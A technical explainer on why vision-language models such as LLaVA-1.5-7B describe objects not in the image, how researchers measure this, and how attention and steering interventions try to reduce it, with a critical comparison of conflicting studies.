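# Steering vision-language models toward what the image shows: choosing the layers, intervening and testing the result

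## How a vision-language model uses an image, and how it comes to describe what is not there

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image. It can caption a photograph, answer a question about it or read a chart, producing text one word or piece of a word at a time. Such models sometimes mention things that are not in the image, an error that researchers call object hallucination. Some methods for reducing this error change the model's internal computation while it writes, for example by shifting its attention toward the image or by adding a vector to the internal states it uses to predict the next word. These methods need no retraining and usually act on only a few of the model's layers. Whether they can help depends on how the image influences the words the model produces.

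### From the image to the next word

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a good running example because many studies of hallucination use it. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from a vision encoder, a projector and a language model with about seven billion parameters (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes, produces a 24 by 24 grid of vectors. Each of the 576 vectors corresponds to a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Information passes between patches in the encoder's 24 layers, so the vector for a patch of tablecloth also reflects what lies around it.

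The language model cannot use these vectors as they are. The projector converts each one into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is a matrix learned in training, and $H_v$ is the resulting set of image tokens. Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, which slightly raised scores on their benchmarks. This model uses 576 image tokens, while MiniGPT-4 uses 32 and LLaVA-NeXT, a successor that cuts large images into tiles, uses up to 2,880.

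The model also turns text into vectors. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole input as one sequence: system tokens (standing instructions), then image tokens, then the tokens of the user's question. The language model processes all of them in the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the language model is Vicuna-7B, which has a stack of 32 decoder layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Each layer has 32 attention heads (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*), for a total of 1,024.

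### Attention and the hidden state

Attention is the only step at which information moves from one token to another, so whatever a generated word owes to the image must pass through it. Suppose the model is about to produce its next token, at step $t$. A single head computes

$$s_{t,i}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_i a_{t,i}\,v_i$$

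The query $q_t$ comes from the current position, and each available token $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Each of these vectors is a hidden state multiplied by a learned matrix. The number of entries in a query or key vector is $d_k$. The attention logit $s_{t,i}$ is high when the query and key point in similar directions. The softmax, the middle formula, turns the logits into attention weights $a_{t,i}$ that are positive and sum to one. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. The head's output $o_t$ is the average of the values $v_i$, weighted by $a_{t,i}$.

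The image attention of that head at that step is the sum of $a_{t,i}$ over the 576 image tokens. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this sum the Visual Attention Ratio in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*.

A token can receive a high attention weight without mattering. Because a head's weights must sum to one, they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The result is an attention sink, a token that draws a great deal of attention while carrying little relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 200 studies of the phenomenon. In text models, the first token is often a sink. Vision-language models inherit that sink and have others among the image tokens, typically on patches of plain background, so some of their image attention goes to patches that contribute almost nothing.

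The layer joins the outputs of its 32 heads, passes them through another learned matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state, the vector that represents a token at that depth. A feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then adds its own contribution. In the notation of Xi and colleagues, with normalisation steps left out,

$$X^{l+1}=X^{l}+\Delta X^{l}_{\text{attn}}+\Delta X^{l}_{\text{ffn}}$$

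where $X^{l}$ holds the hidden states of all tokens as they enter layer $l$. A layer adds to what it receives and does not replace it, so a change made in layer 10 travels on to layer 32 unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the current position by a matrix with one entry for every token in its vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers sometimes apply this last step early, to a hidden state from a middle layer, to see which word it already resembles. They call the technique the logit lens.

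The model does all this in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass and stores the keys and values of every token. During decoding, it generates one token at a time, and later tokens can attend to each new one. No token can attend to those after it. Since the image precedes the question, the hidden states of the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks, and the model does not revise them as it generates the answer. An intervention can act in either phase or both.

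### Why the text departs from the image

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied the problem in older captioning systems. One system described a woman talking on a phone "while sitting on a bench" when no bench was visible. On a standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, depending on the system.

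A captioning system that names an absent object has likely either misread the image or followed habits of language, naming whatever usually comes next. To distinguish these causes, one study trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the same mistake. When a captioning system added a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli, the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's first guess after "broccoli and a" was fork. Systems that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's.

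Object hallucination persisted in models built on far larger language models. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the original LLaVA was asked for short captions, 32.7% of them contained a hallucinated object, against 13.0% for OSCAR, a smaller and older model. In the four models examined more closely, around half of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most frequent object types in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs from which developers had built much of the training data. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often accompany one. This pattern is consistent with linguistic habit but does not prove it, since a vision encoder could also learn to expect a chair beside a table.

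In the usual explanation, visual information also loses influence as the answer grows, which Zou, Gao and colleagues (2025) call "dilution" in *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models*. In their example, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly mentions books scattered across a room, then adds a nonexistent cup "placed on a surface", apparently because surfaces tend to have cups on them. The softmax alone causes some dilution. A head that spread its attention evenly over 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens would give the image 90% of it, but only 69% after 200 more tokens of answer. Real heads spread their attention far less evenly, and researchers dispute whether hallucinating models neglect the image at all. Jiang and colleagues object that work on language habits has overlooked errors in how the model processes the image.

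### Two places to intervene

The formulas above show where one can intervene. An attention intervention changes the logits $s_{t,i}$ or the weights $a_{t,i}$, usually to raise those of image tokens. Steering instead adds a vector to the hidden states $X^{l}$ or to the output of chosen heads. If the weights still sum to one, an attention intervention can only mix the values already present in the sequence in new proportions, so it helps when those values contain the evidence but the head gives it too little weight. A steering vector can push the hidden state in a direction that no token in the sequence supplies. This allows changes that reweighting can't make, but it can also push the model toward something that has no basis in the image.

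Steering came from work on text-only models. Three methods from 2023 set the pattern. Activation addition subtracts the hidden states of one example prompt from those of a contrasting one and adds the difference while the model writes. Contrastive activation addition averages such differences over many labelled pairs, which removes much of what is peculiar to any single pair. Inference-time intervention, whose aim was more truthful answers, trains small classifiers on the outputs of attention heads, picks the heads that best separate true from false statements, and shifts only those. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, give a general form for the averaged version. For a set $D$ of questions $q$, each with a preferred answer $r_+$ and an undesired answer $r_-$,

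$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big[P(q\oplus r_+)-P(q\oplus r_-)\big],\qquad H\leftarrow H+\lambda v$$

where $P$ reads the hidden state at the chosen layer (that of the last token, or the mean over all tokens), $\oplus$ joins question and answer, $H$ holds the hidden states at that layer, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Early methods applied the same vector to every input. Interest has since grown quickly: of the 116 works that Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews, 48 act on internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026, although the review deliberately concentrates on steering.

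### How researchers count hallucinations

Nearly every test of these methods uses the same few measures. Suppose annotators have marked a person, a dining table, a bowl, a cup and a chair in a photograph of a meal, and the model's caption mentions a person, a table, a bowl and a fork.

| Measure | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-s | Share of captions with at least one hallucinated object | The fork puts this caption on the list; 240 such captions in 500 make 48% |
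| CHAIR-i | Share of object mentions that are hallucinated | One of four mentions, the fork, is false: 25% |
| Object recall | Share of the objects really in the image that the caption mentions | Three of five: 60% |
| POPE | Correctness on yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image | "Is there a fork in the image?" The right answer is no |
| Yes-rate | Share of yes/no questions that the model answers with yes | 1,800 of 3,000: 60%, where 50% would be right |
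| AMBER coverage | Share of AMBER's annotated objects that a description mentions, averaged over images | Six of twelve objects, the floor included: 50% |

Rohrbach and colleagues devised the two CHAIR scores, which cover only the 80 object types labelled in MSCOCO. A program matches the caption's nouns to those types, so that "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It then checks each object against both the image labels and captions written by people, because using either alone made hallucination look more common than it was. Current practice is fairly uniform. Both Zou and colleagues and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) use the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allow up to 512 tokens. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports object recall, which helps reveal when a model has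 improved its CHAIR scores by mentioning fewer objects.

POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced, tests a model with yes-or-no questions about objects, so it doesn't require parsing captions. It uses six questions for each of 500 images, and half of them are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset (the "popular" setting), or from those that most often occur together with the objects in the image (the "adversarial" setting). The main score is F1, which combines the share of the model's yes answers that are right with the share of present objects it confirms. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 87.3 on the random setting, 86.1 on popular and 84.2 on adversarial. The yes-rate, the share of questions a model answers with yes, should be reported with F1 because a model that always says yes still scores 66.7. The original LLaVA had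 yes-rates between 95% and 99%.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a separate benchmark of 1,004 images annotated by hand. The annotations include background items such as carpets and floors, and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) counts 337 object types in the benchmark. Besides the coverage score, which its tables call Cover, AMBER has its own CHAIR score for false mentions, Hal for the share of descriptions with any hallucination, and Cog for objects that annotators thought a model might hallucinate. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 51.0% of the objects present (Cover), and 36.4% of its descriptions contained a hallucination (Hal).

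AMBER's CHAIR and the original CHAIR-i can give different scores for the same captions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that AMBER scores each image and averages the results, while CHAIR-i pools all mentions. If one caption has one false object out of two mentioned and another has none out of eight, pooling gives 10% and averaging gives 25%. All these scores have weaknesses, the main one being that a model can improve some of them by describing less of the image.

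### Visual error in current models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at nearly everything, but they still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. On a score that requires consistent success, switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its result by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks.

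More than half of the questions include an image, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the 73% does not measure the share of visual errors in everyday use. One of the 18 models assigned the causes, and people only spot-checked them, although a second model produced almost the same share (72%). *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception.

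For steering, the kind of error matters more than the total. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the most common errors are misjudging positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). CHAIR and POPE measure neither. In 8% of wrong answers, the model makes an error closer to the habit-driven ones described above. It solves the familiar version of a puzzle or accepts a false premise instead of reading the detail that differs. A method that makes the text depend more on the image might reduce these errors, but a lower hallucination score does not show whether the method also helps a model count overlapping keys.

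Outside researchers cannot investigate that question in the 18 models. Anyone with an account can send a commercial model an image and read the reply, but attention interventions and steering require reading and overwriting numbers in the middle of the computation. Huang lists this requirement as "activation hooks", code attached to a layer, whereas methods that add retrieved documents to the prompt or revise a finished draft need only a text interface. Independent tests therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Zou and colleagues, for example, worked with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Idefics2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, none larger than about 13 billion parameters. Only the companies that hold the weights of the leading commercial models can test whether results from open-weight models carry over to the commercial ones.

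## Checking whether the model neglects the image

Attention interventions are usually based on the assumption that a model attends too little to the image when it hallucinates. Anyone with an open-weight model can test this by comparing image attention for hallucinated object words with image attention for words for objects that are in the image. Several groups have done this, mostly on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some found clearly less image attention for hallucinated words, and one found no shortage. Another found that the result reversed after controlling for each word's position in the caption.

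### Measuring image attention for each object word

The researcher has the model caption a few hundred or a few thousand labelled photographs and saves its attention weights at every step. The CHAIR program then picks out the object words and marks each one as real or hallucinated. For each object word, the researcher uses the weights from the step that generated it. When a word has several tokens, researchers usually keep only the first token's weights.

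In LLaVA-1.5-7B this gives 1,024 values of image attention per object word, one for each head in each layer. To compare words, researchers boil these down to a single score. Jiang and colleagues average over the heads of each layer and add up layers 5 to 18, where they think visual information flows into the word that the model is about to produce:

$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{-}18}(y)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{VAR}^{(l,h)}(y)$$

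Here $H$ is the number of heads, 32, and $\text{VAR}^{(l,h)}(y)$ is the image attention of head $h$ in layer $l$ when the model generates word $y$. The sum covers fourteen layers, so the score cannot exceed 14.

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, use attention logits instead of weights. Their score for a layer is the mean logit over all heads and all image tokens:

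$$h_l=\frac{1}{H\,|I|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in I}s^{(l,h)}_{t,i}$$

where $I$ is the set of image tokens. The two scores can disagree, because an attention weight depends on how the image logits compare with the text logits. Suppose a head has two image tokens and one text token to choose from. If all three logits are 0, the image gets 67% of the attention. If the image logits are −5 and the text logit is −7, the mean image logit is far lower, yet the image gets 94%. On the other hand, the softmax dilutes summed weights as a caption grows, whereas a mean logit has no such built-in decline.

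### Evidence that hallucinated words get less

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 random images from the MSCOCO validation set, always taking the most probable next token. The captions contained 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words. Real words had a mean score of 1.70 and hallucinated words 1.25, or about 12% and 9% of the attention in each layer. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance with this many words (t = 32.4). Real words also had the higher mean score in three other models.

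However, the score is only moderately good at detecting hallucinated words. A randomly chosen real word scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 74% is the AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups.

The results for the other models also suggest that there is no fixed threshold for sufficient image attention. Shikra, another seven-billion-parameter model, gives the image about 53% of its attention for real words and 49% for hallucinated ones in the corresponding layers. Its hallucinated words get roughly four times as much image attention as LLaVA's real ones, yet it hallucinated in slightly more of its captions (57.6%, compared with 53.0% for LLaVA). Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such uniformly high attention weakens their score.

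Jana and colleagues collected about 3,000 object mentions from 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions, sorted them by mean image logit, and divided them into nine equal groups. About 28% of the mentions in the lowest-logit group were hallucinations, compared with roughly 9% to 12% in the groups with higher logits. They conclude that the logit predicts hallucination directly, and they use it to decide when to steer.

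The lowest group is clearly riskier, but it contains a minority of the errors. Even if every other group had a hallucination rate of only 9%, the lowest group would contain just 28% of the hallucinated words. Most hallucinations occur when the image logits look ordinary, so a method that acts only on unusually low logits would miss them unless its threshold were so high that it also acted on many correct words.

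*PAS* (2025) reports that the more attention goes to the text the model has already generated, the more likely the next object word is to be a hallucination. This isn't fully independent of the findings above, because a head's attention weights sum to one and attention to earlier text is partly taken from the image.

All three comparisons pool words from the whole caption. A word near the end has more text before it than a word near the start, and may differ in other ways. Jiang and colleagues plotted where real and hallucinated words occur, but their statistical test compares the overall averages.

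### Comparing words at the same position

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *HaloProbe*, taking position into account. They also used LLaVA-1.5-7B and layers 5 to 18, with captions for 5,000 MSCOCO images. Their score differs slightly from that of Jiang and colleagues because it averages the weights on the 20 most attended image patches instead of summing over all 576.

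When all words were pooled, words for real objects again had more image attention than hallucinated ones. But image attention falls as a caption proceeds, for both kinds of word, and real objects tend to come earlier. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position, hallucinated words had at least as much image attention as real ones at most positions. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses within its subgroups.

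An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Real words | Hallucinated words |
|---|---|---|
| Image attention of early words | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Image attention of late words | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Share of words that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Average over all words | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated words have slightly more image attention both early and late. The averages reverse the order because they give the two positions different weights:

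$$0.8\times0.30+0.2\times0.10=0.26,\qquad 0.2\times0.32+0.8\times0.12=0.16$$

If half of the real words and half of the hallucinated words came early, their averages would be 0.20 and 0.22, respectively. The 0.10 gap in the pooled data comes entirely from how early or late the words appear.

Repetition also distorts the comparison. The first mention of an object draws more image attention than later mentions, whether or not the object is in the image. Captions often return to real objects but usually mention a hallucinated one only once, so first mentions make up a larger share of the hallucinated words and raise their average attention at any given position. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared. Their data therefore suggest that hallucinated words get about as much image attention in these layers as words for real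 objects.

Controlling for position would remove some of the effect of neglect if image attention fades as a caption grows and this fading causes hallucinations. Even then, among words at the same position, those with less image attention should more often be wrong, and the averages show no sign of this. Errors may come late because of something else that changes along a caption. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may mention large, conspicuous objects first. If so, later words would name things that are harder to see, and the model would make more mistakes on them however its attention was distributed.

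That study also shows that position alone is a useful warning sign in ordinary captions, but when the order of the objects varies, it works no better than methods that look only at the model's output. Detectors based on SVAR and on attention to earlier text also perform worse when the order varies, and are less effective than methods that read the hidden states.

Zohrabi and colleagues found a similar weakness in a detector they had trained on ordinary captions. They tested it on hallucinated words from positions 10 to 30 and real words from positions 110 to 130, the reverse of the usual order. Its accuracy was 52.7%, close to guessing. Their own method still uses position, but a separate network learns the effect of position, so the detector relies on it less. This method reached 62.3%, which is still poor.

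Attention is still a useful signal, but averaging it over heads and layers discards most of the information. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a small network to detect hallucinated words from the separate attention values of all 1,024 heads, together with measures of the model's confidence and the word's position and repetition. It reached an AUROC of 93.5%, which fell to 82.8% without the attention values. Because attention falls over the course of a caption, the network could have used it to infer position. To rule this out, they also trained and tested the network on data in which real and hallucinated words were equally common at each position, and the AUROC was still 87.7%. Individual heads evidently behave differently when the model hallucinates, even though the average attention to the image barely changes.

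### What the attended patches contain

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 random MSCOCO images and measured the attention from object words to the image in later layers (20 to 27), where it peaks. They found no systematic difference between words for real objects and words for hallucinated ones, and concluded that insufficient visual attention does not cause object hallucination.

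This conclusion is too broad because the measurement does not rule out a shortage of image attention in earlier layers. The comparison also pools words from all positions in the caption, although that may matter less here. Zohrabi and colleagues report that for first mentions, image attention drops quickly along the caption in the first ten layers but stays fairly stable in the last ten. If it is also stable in layers 20 to 27, position cannot cause much of a difference there. That would explain why a pooled comparison shows a difference in layers 5 to 18 but none in later layers.

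Having found equal amounts of attention, Wang and colleagues asked what was in the patches that received it. Their check works as follows:

1. They treat a generated token as an object word if its image attention in layers 20 to 27 exceeds 0.15. Other words attend to the image much less.
2. They take the image tokens that receive the most attention, three in their experiments.
3. They apply the logit lens to the hidden states of these image tokens, which gives the most probable vocabulary word for each.
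4. They compare these words with the object word, using a measure of similarity in meaning so that "vehicle" can match "car". If the words do not match, they flag the object as a hallucination.

When the model wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, the patches it attended to decoded to "suit" and "lug", fragments of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it invented a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to a phone. In a test on 500 images, 79% of the words the check flagged were hallucinations (precision), and it flagged 80% of all hallucinations (recall). The SVAR score reached 65% precision and 72% recall in the same test.

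The check depends on reading the right layers. Jiang and colleagues found that image tokens decode to words that fit their patches only in layers 19 to 26, and hardly at all before that. They number the layers from 0, while Wang and colleagues number the last layer 32, so the two ranges appear to be the same eight layers. The check also depends on the logit lens, which may fail to decode a small or unusual object even though it is in the image.

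Wang and colleagues then tested what happens without the attended patches. For each hallucinated word they covered the most attended patches in the image, for example with the image's average colour, and had the model write the description again. They sorted the results into two causes:

- **Ambiguous regions.** The hallucinated word disappears. The model had apparently misread something unclear, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that it called a bowl.
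- **Expectation from context.** The word remains, and attention moves to other patches. These often decode correctly to objects that are in the image, but the model still names the absent one, such as a microwave in a kitchen.

Ambiguous regions were about twice as common, which fits poorly with the neglect hypothesis. In roughly two-thirds of cases, removing the patches the model attended to most eliminated the hallucination. More attention to those patches would presumably have made the error more likely.

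The ratio needs a baseline, though, because any change to an image can alter a caption. Some hallucinated words would vanish whichever patches were covered, and Wang and colleagues' rule attributes all of these to ambiguous regions. Covering the same number of randomly chosen patches would show how many words disappear for reasons unrelated to attention. The distinction between the two causes resembles the older one between misreading an image and following habits of language, and a single error may well involve both.

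Each cause has its own remedy. For ambiguous regions, Wang and colleagues simply keep the description that the model wrote from the masked image. For expectation from context, they change how it chooses the next token:

$$p_t=\text{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)\,W_U h_{\text{max}}+\alpha\,z_{\text{mask}}\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{max}}$ is the hidden state of the most attended image token and $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, so their product is the logit lens output for that patch. $z_{\text{mask}}$ is the model's own scores given the masked image, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A lower $\alpha$ gives more weight to what the patch appears to show.

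Applying both remedies reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions containing a hallucination from 49.8% to 26.8%. The attention intervention by Jiang and colleagues reached 32.1% in the same test. On AMBER, object coverage was 51.2%, against 51.0% without any remedy, so the improvement did not come from naming fewer objects. The method is slower, since the model has to write a description, mask the image and write again. These results support treating the two causes separately, but they do not prove that the sorting is correct, because masking followed by a second attempt might help for other reasons.

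### Scattered attention

Other studies examine how widely attention spreads over the image. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that attention for real object words is compact and falls on the relevant patches, while attention for hallucinated words scatters over unrelated regions. Jiang and colleagues had noticed something similar in individual examples. The attention heads attended to different details of a real bus, but to several different objects when the model hallucinated people.

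The usual measure of spread is entropy, which is zero when all attention falls on one patch and highest when every patch gets the same amount. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, average the weights over the heads of a layer and compute

$$D=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\log a_i$$

over the $n$ image tokens (they also add a tiny constant inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero). Hallucinated words had significantly higher values than real ones.

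There is a catch in this formula. The weights $a_i$ sum to the image attention, which is less than one, and the formula does not rescale them. Let $m$ be the total image attention and $p_i=a_i/m$ the share of it on each patch. Then

$$D=m\,H(p)-m\log m$$

where $H(p)$ is the true entropy of the spread. The score therefore mixes how much attention the image gets with how widely it scatters. Suppose one word gives the image 30% of its attention, spread evenly over 20 patches, and another gives it 10%, spread evenly over all 576. The second is far more scattered, but it scores only 0.87, against 1.26 for the first. A higher score for hallucinated words could mean more scatter, more image attention or both.

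Li and colleagues avoid this problem in a second measurement. They rescale each head's weights to sum to one and calculate how far each head departs from its layer's average. When heads disagreed more, the model was less certain about the next token and hallucinated more often. They also show that image attention fades over a caption, and that hallucinations cluster late and where image attention is low. Zohrabi and colleagues' analysis shows why this pattern, which is again pooled, can't establish neglect.

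Even properly scaled entropy over patches can mislead. A large sofa covers many patches, and a flock of sheep is spread across the picture, so attention to either will look scattered although the model is looking at the right thing. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, therefore use a separate network to divide the image into kinds of object and background. They add up the rescaled attention within each kind and compute

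$$\text{SAE}=-\frac{1}{\log|C|}\sum_{c\in C}p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $C$ is the set of kinds in the image and $p(c)$ is the share of image attention on kind $c$. The score runs from 0 to 1. In an image with four kinds, attention divided equally between two separate dogs scores 0, because both are dogs. Attention divided equally between a dog and a sofa scores 0.5.

To detect hallucinations, Song and colleagues multiply the total image attention by $1-\text{SAE}$, so a word scores well only if its image attention is both high and concentrated. On 1,000 images, this gave an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.749 for the amount of attention alone. Scatter therefore adds only a little information in this form. The test also does not control for word position, and late words may have more scattered attention whether or not they are correct.

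### Which findings conflict

The main comparisons all use LLaVA-1.5-7B and MSCOCO images, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from the models or datasets, which differ less than the methods.

| Study | What it measures | Layers | Compares words at the same position? | Result for hallucinated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Total weight on the image | 5–18 | No | Less |
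| Jana and colleagues | Mean logit on the image | Each layer separately | No | Most common where the logit is lowest |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | Mean weight on the 20 most attended patches | 5–18 | Yes | As much or more; about equal for first mentions |
| Wang and colleagues | Total weight on the image | 20–27 | No | Equal |
| Li and colleagues | Entropy of the weights on the image | Each layer separately | No | Higher |

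Jiang and colleagues find more image attention for real words than for hallucinated ones when they pool all positions, and so do Zohrabi and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about what this means. Zohrabi and colleagues have the stronger case, because their analysis reproduces the pooled gap and then explains it. The score counts only the 20 most attended patches, so it would understate the image attention of hallucinated words if that attention is more scattered. Correcting for this would further weaken the case that the model neglects the image.

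Wang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues measure nearly the same quantity in different layers, so both results can be true. The logit result is harder to compare with these because a mean logit is not a share of attention. The pooled groups also don't show whether the least attended words are simply those that come late in the caption. Sorting the same 3,000 mentions by logit within each part of the caption would settle that question.

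Findings conflict on whether attention is focused or diffuse when a model hallucinates. In an example from Wang and colleagues, attention converges on a hallucinated bowl in layers 20 to 27 just as it does on a real chair, while the work on scattered attention describes diffuse attention as typical of hallucinations. The two might describe different errors. Attention would be focused when the model misreads a region, and diffuse when a word comes from context and so has no proper target in the image. This would fit Li and colleagues' data, in which entropy has two peaks for hallucinated words and one for real words, but neither paper tests the idea.

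We also cannot tell from these comparisons whether raising image attention works. Jiang and colleagues' intervention raises it in layers 5 to 18 and reduces hallucination scores, but it could help even if the model had not been neglecting the image. The evidence therefore weakens the usual explanation, that such methods correct neglect of the image, more than it weakens the case for using them.

### What to record before intervening

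Anyone planning an intervention can collect the necessary data from one captioning run on a few hundred labelled images. For every object word, it is worth saving:

- whether the object is real, where the word stands in the caption, and whether it is the first mention;
- the image attention of every head in every layer, before any averaging, along with the logits;
- the most attended patches, how widely attention spreads after rescaling, and what the logit lens reads from those patches in the later middle layers;
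- for hallucinated words, whether the word survives when one covers those patches, and whether it survives when one covers the same number of random patches.

The notes should also record whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1, since it is easy to be off by one layer when copying settings from a paper.

The comparison should then use only first mentions, within narrow ranges of position. If hallucinated words still get less image attention than real words, that is a good reason to raise it, preferably in the layers and heads where the gap appears. If they get as much and the attended patches decode to the correct objects, the visual evidence has reached the model but context outweighs it, and intervening closer to the point where the model chooses the word may help more. If the attended patches are ambiguous, raising attention across the whole image could strengthen the misreading too.

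## Changing the attention weights directly

In an attention intervention, the chosen layers compute their queries, keys and logits as usual at each decoding step. The added code then changes the logits of some tokens before the softmax, or edits the weights after it and rescales them to sum to one. The rest of the layer runs normally on the new mixture of values.

Wang and colleagues, among others, have cast doubt on the idea that the model neglects the image, so it helps to separate what each rule does to the attention weights from the reason given for it.

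### What a change in the logits does

The simplest rule adds the same number $b$ to the logit of every image token. Let $I$ be the sum of $e^{s_i}$ over the image tokens and $T$ the same sum over all other tokens. A head's image attention before the change, $m$, and after it, $m'$, are

$$m=\frac{I}{I+T},\qquad m'=\frac{e^{b}I}{e^{b}I+T},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m'}{1-m'}=e^{b}\,\frac{m}{1-m}$$

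The rule multiplies the ratio of attention on image tokens to attention on other tokens by $e^b$. If $b=\ln 2\approx0.69$, the ratio doubles. A head that gives the image 0.10 of its attention has a ratio of 1 to 9. Doubling it gives 2 to 9, which raises the image's share of attention to 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Image attention before | After adding ln 2 | After adding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
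| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Raising a head's attention to the image lowers its attention to everything else. When image attention rises from 0.10 to 0.45, the total for all other tokens, including the user's question and the text already written, falls from 0.90 to 0.55. The ratio between the weights of any two image tokens stays the same, so an attention sink on a blank wall gains by the same factor as the patch that shows the fork.

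Multiplying a token's weight by $c$ after the softmax and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1 has the same effect as adding $\ln c$ to its logit, so methods that edit logits can be compared with methods that edit weights.

### Raising the image logits

In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) proposed PAI, which later papers often use as a baseline. They first took descriptions that mentioned an object that was not in the image, removed the image, and had the model continue from the text before that object. In a substantial share of cases, it named the same object again. They call this "text inertia" and attribute it to neglect of the image tokens during generation.

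At each step, PAI changes the logits of the image tokens in every head of the layers it acts on:

$$s_{t,i}\leftarrow s_{t,i}+\alpha\,|s_{t,i}|\qquad\text{for every image token } i$$

Liu and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$ for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4. They leave the earliest layers unchanged and start at the layer where the first token has become an attention sink.

The PAI paper describes the rule as amplifying attention in its original direction, but this is true only of positive logits. With $\alpha=0.5$, logits of 4 and 2 become 6 and 3, which strengthens the head's preference for the first patch. Logits of −2 and −6 become −1 and −3, which weakens the preference, reducing the first patch's weight from 55 times the second's to only 7 times. Adding a constant to all of a head's logits does not change its weights, so two heads with identical weights can have different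 weights after the rule is applied. The sign of the image logits is worth checking before applying PAI to a new model.

PAI also has a second part. It runs the model again without the image and combines the two sets of next-token scores:

$$z=\gamma\,z_{\text{with image}}-(\gamma-1)\,z_{\text{without image}}$$

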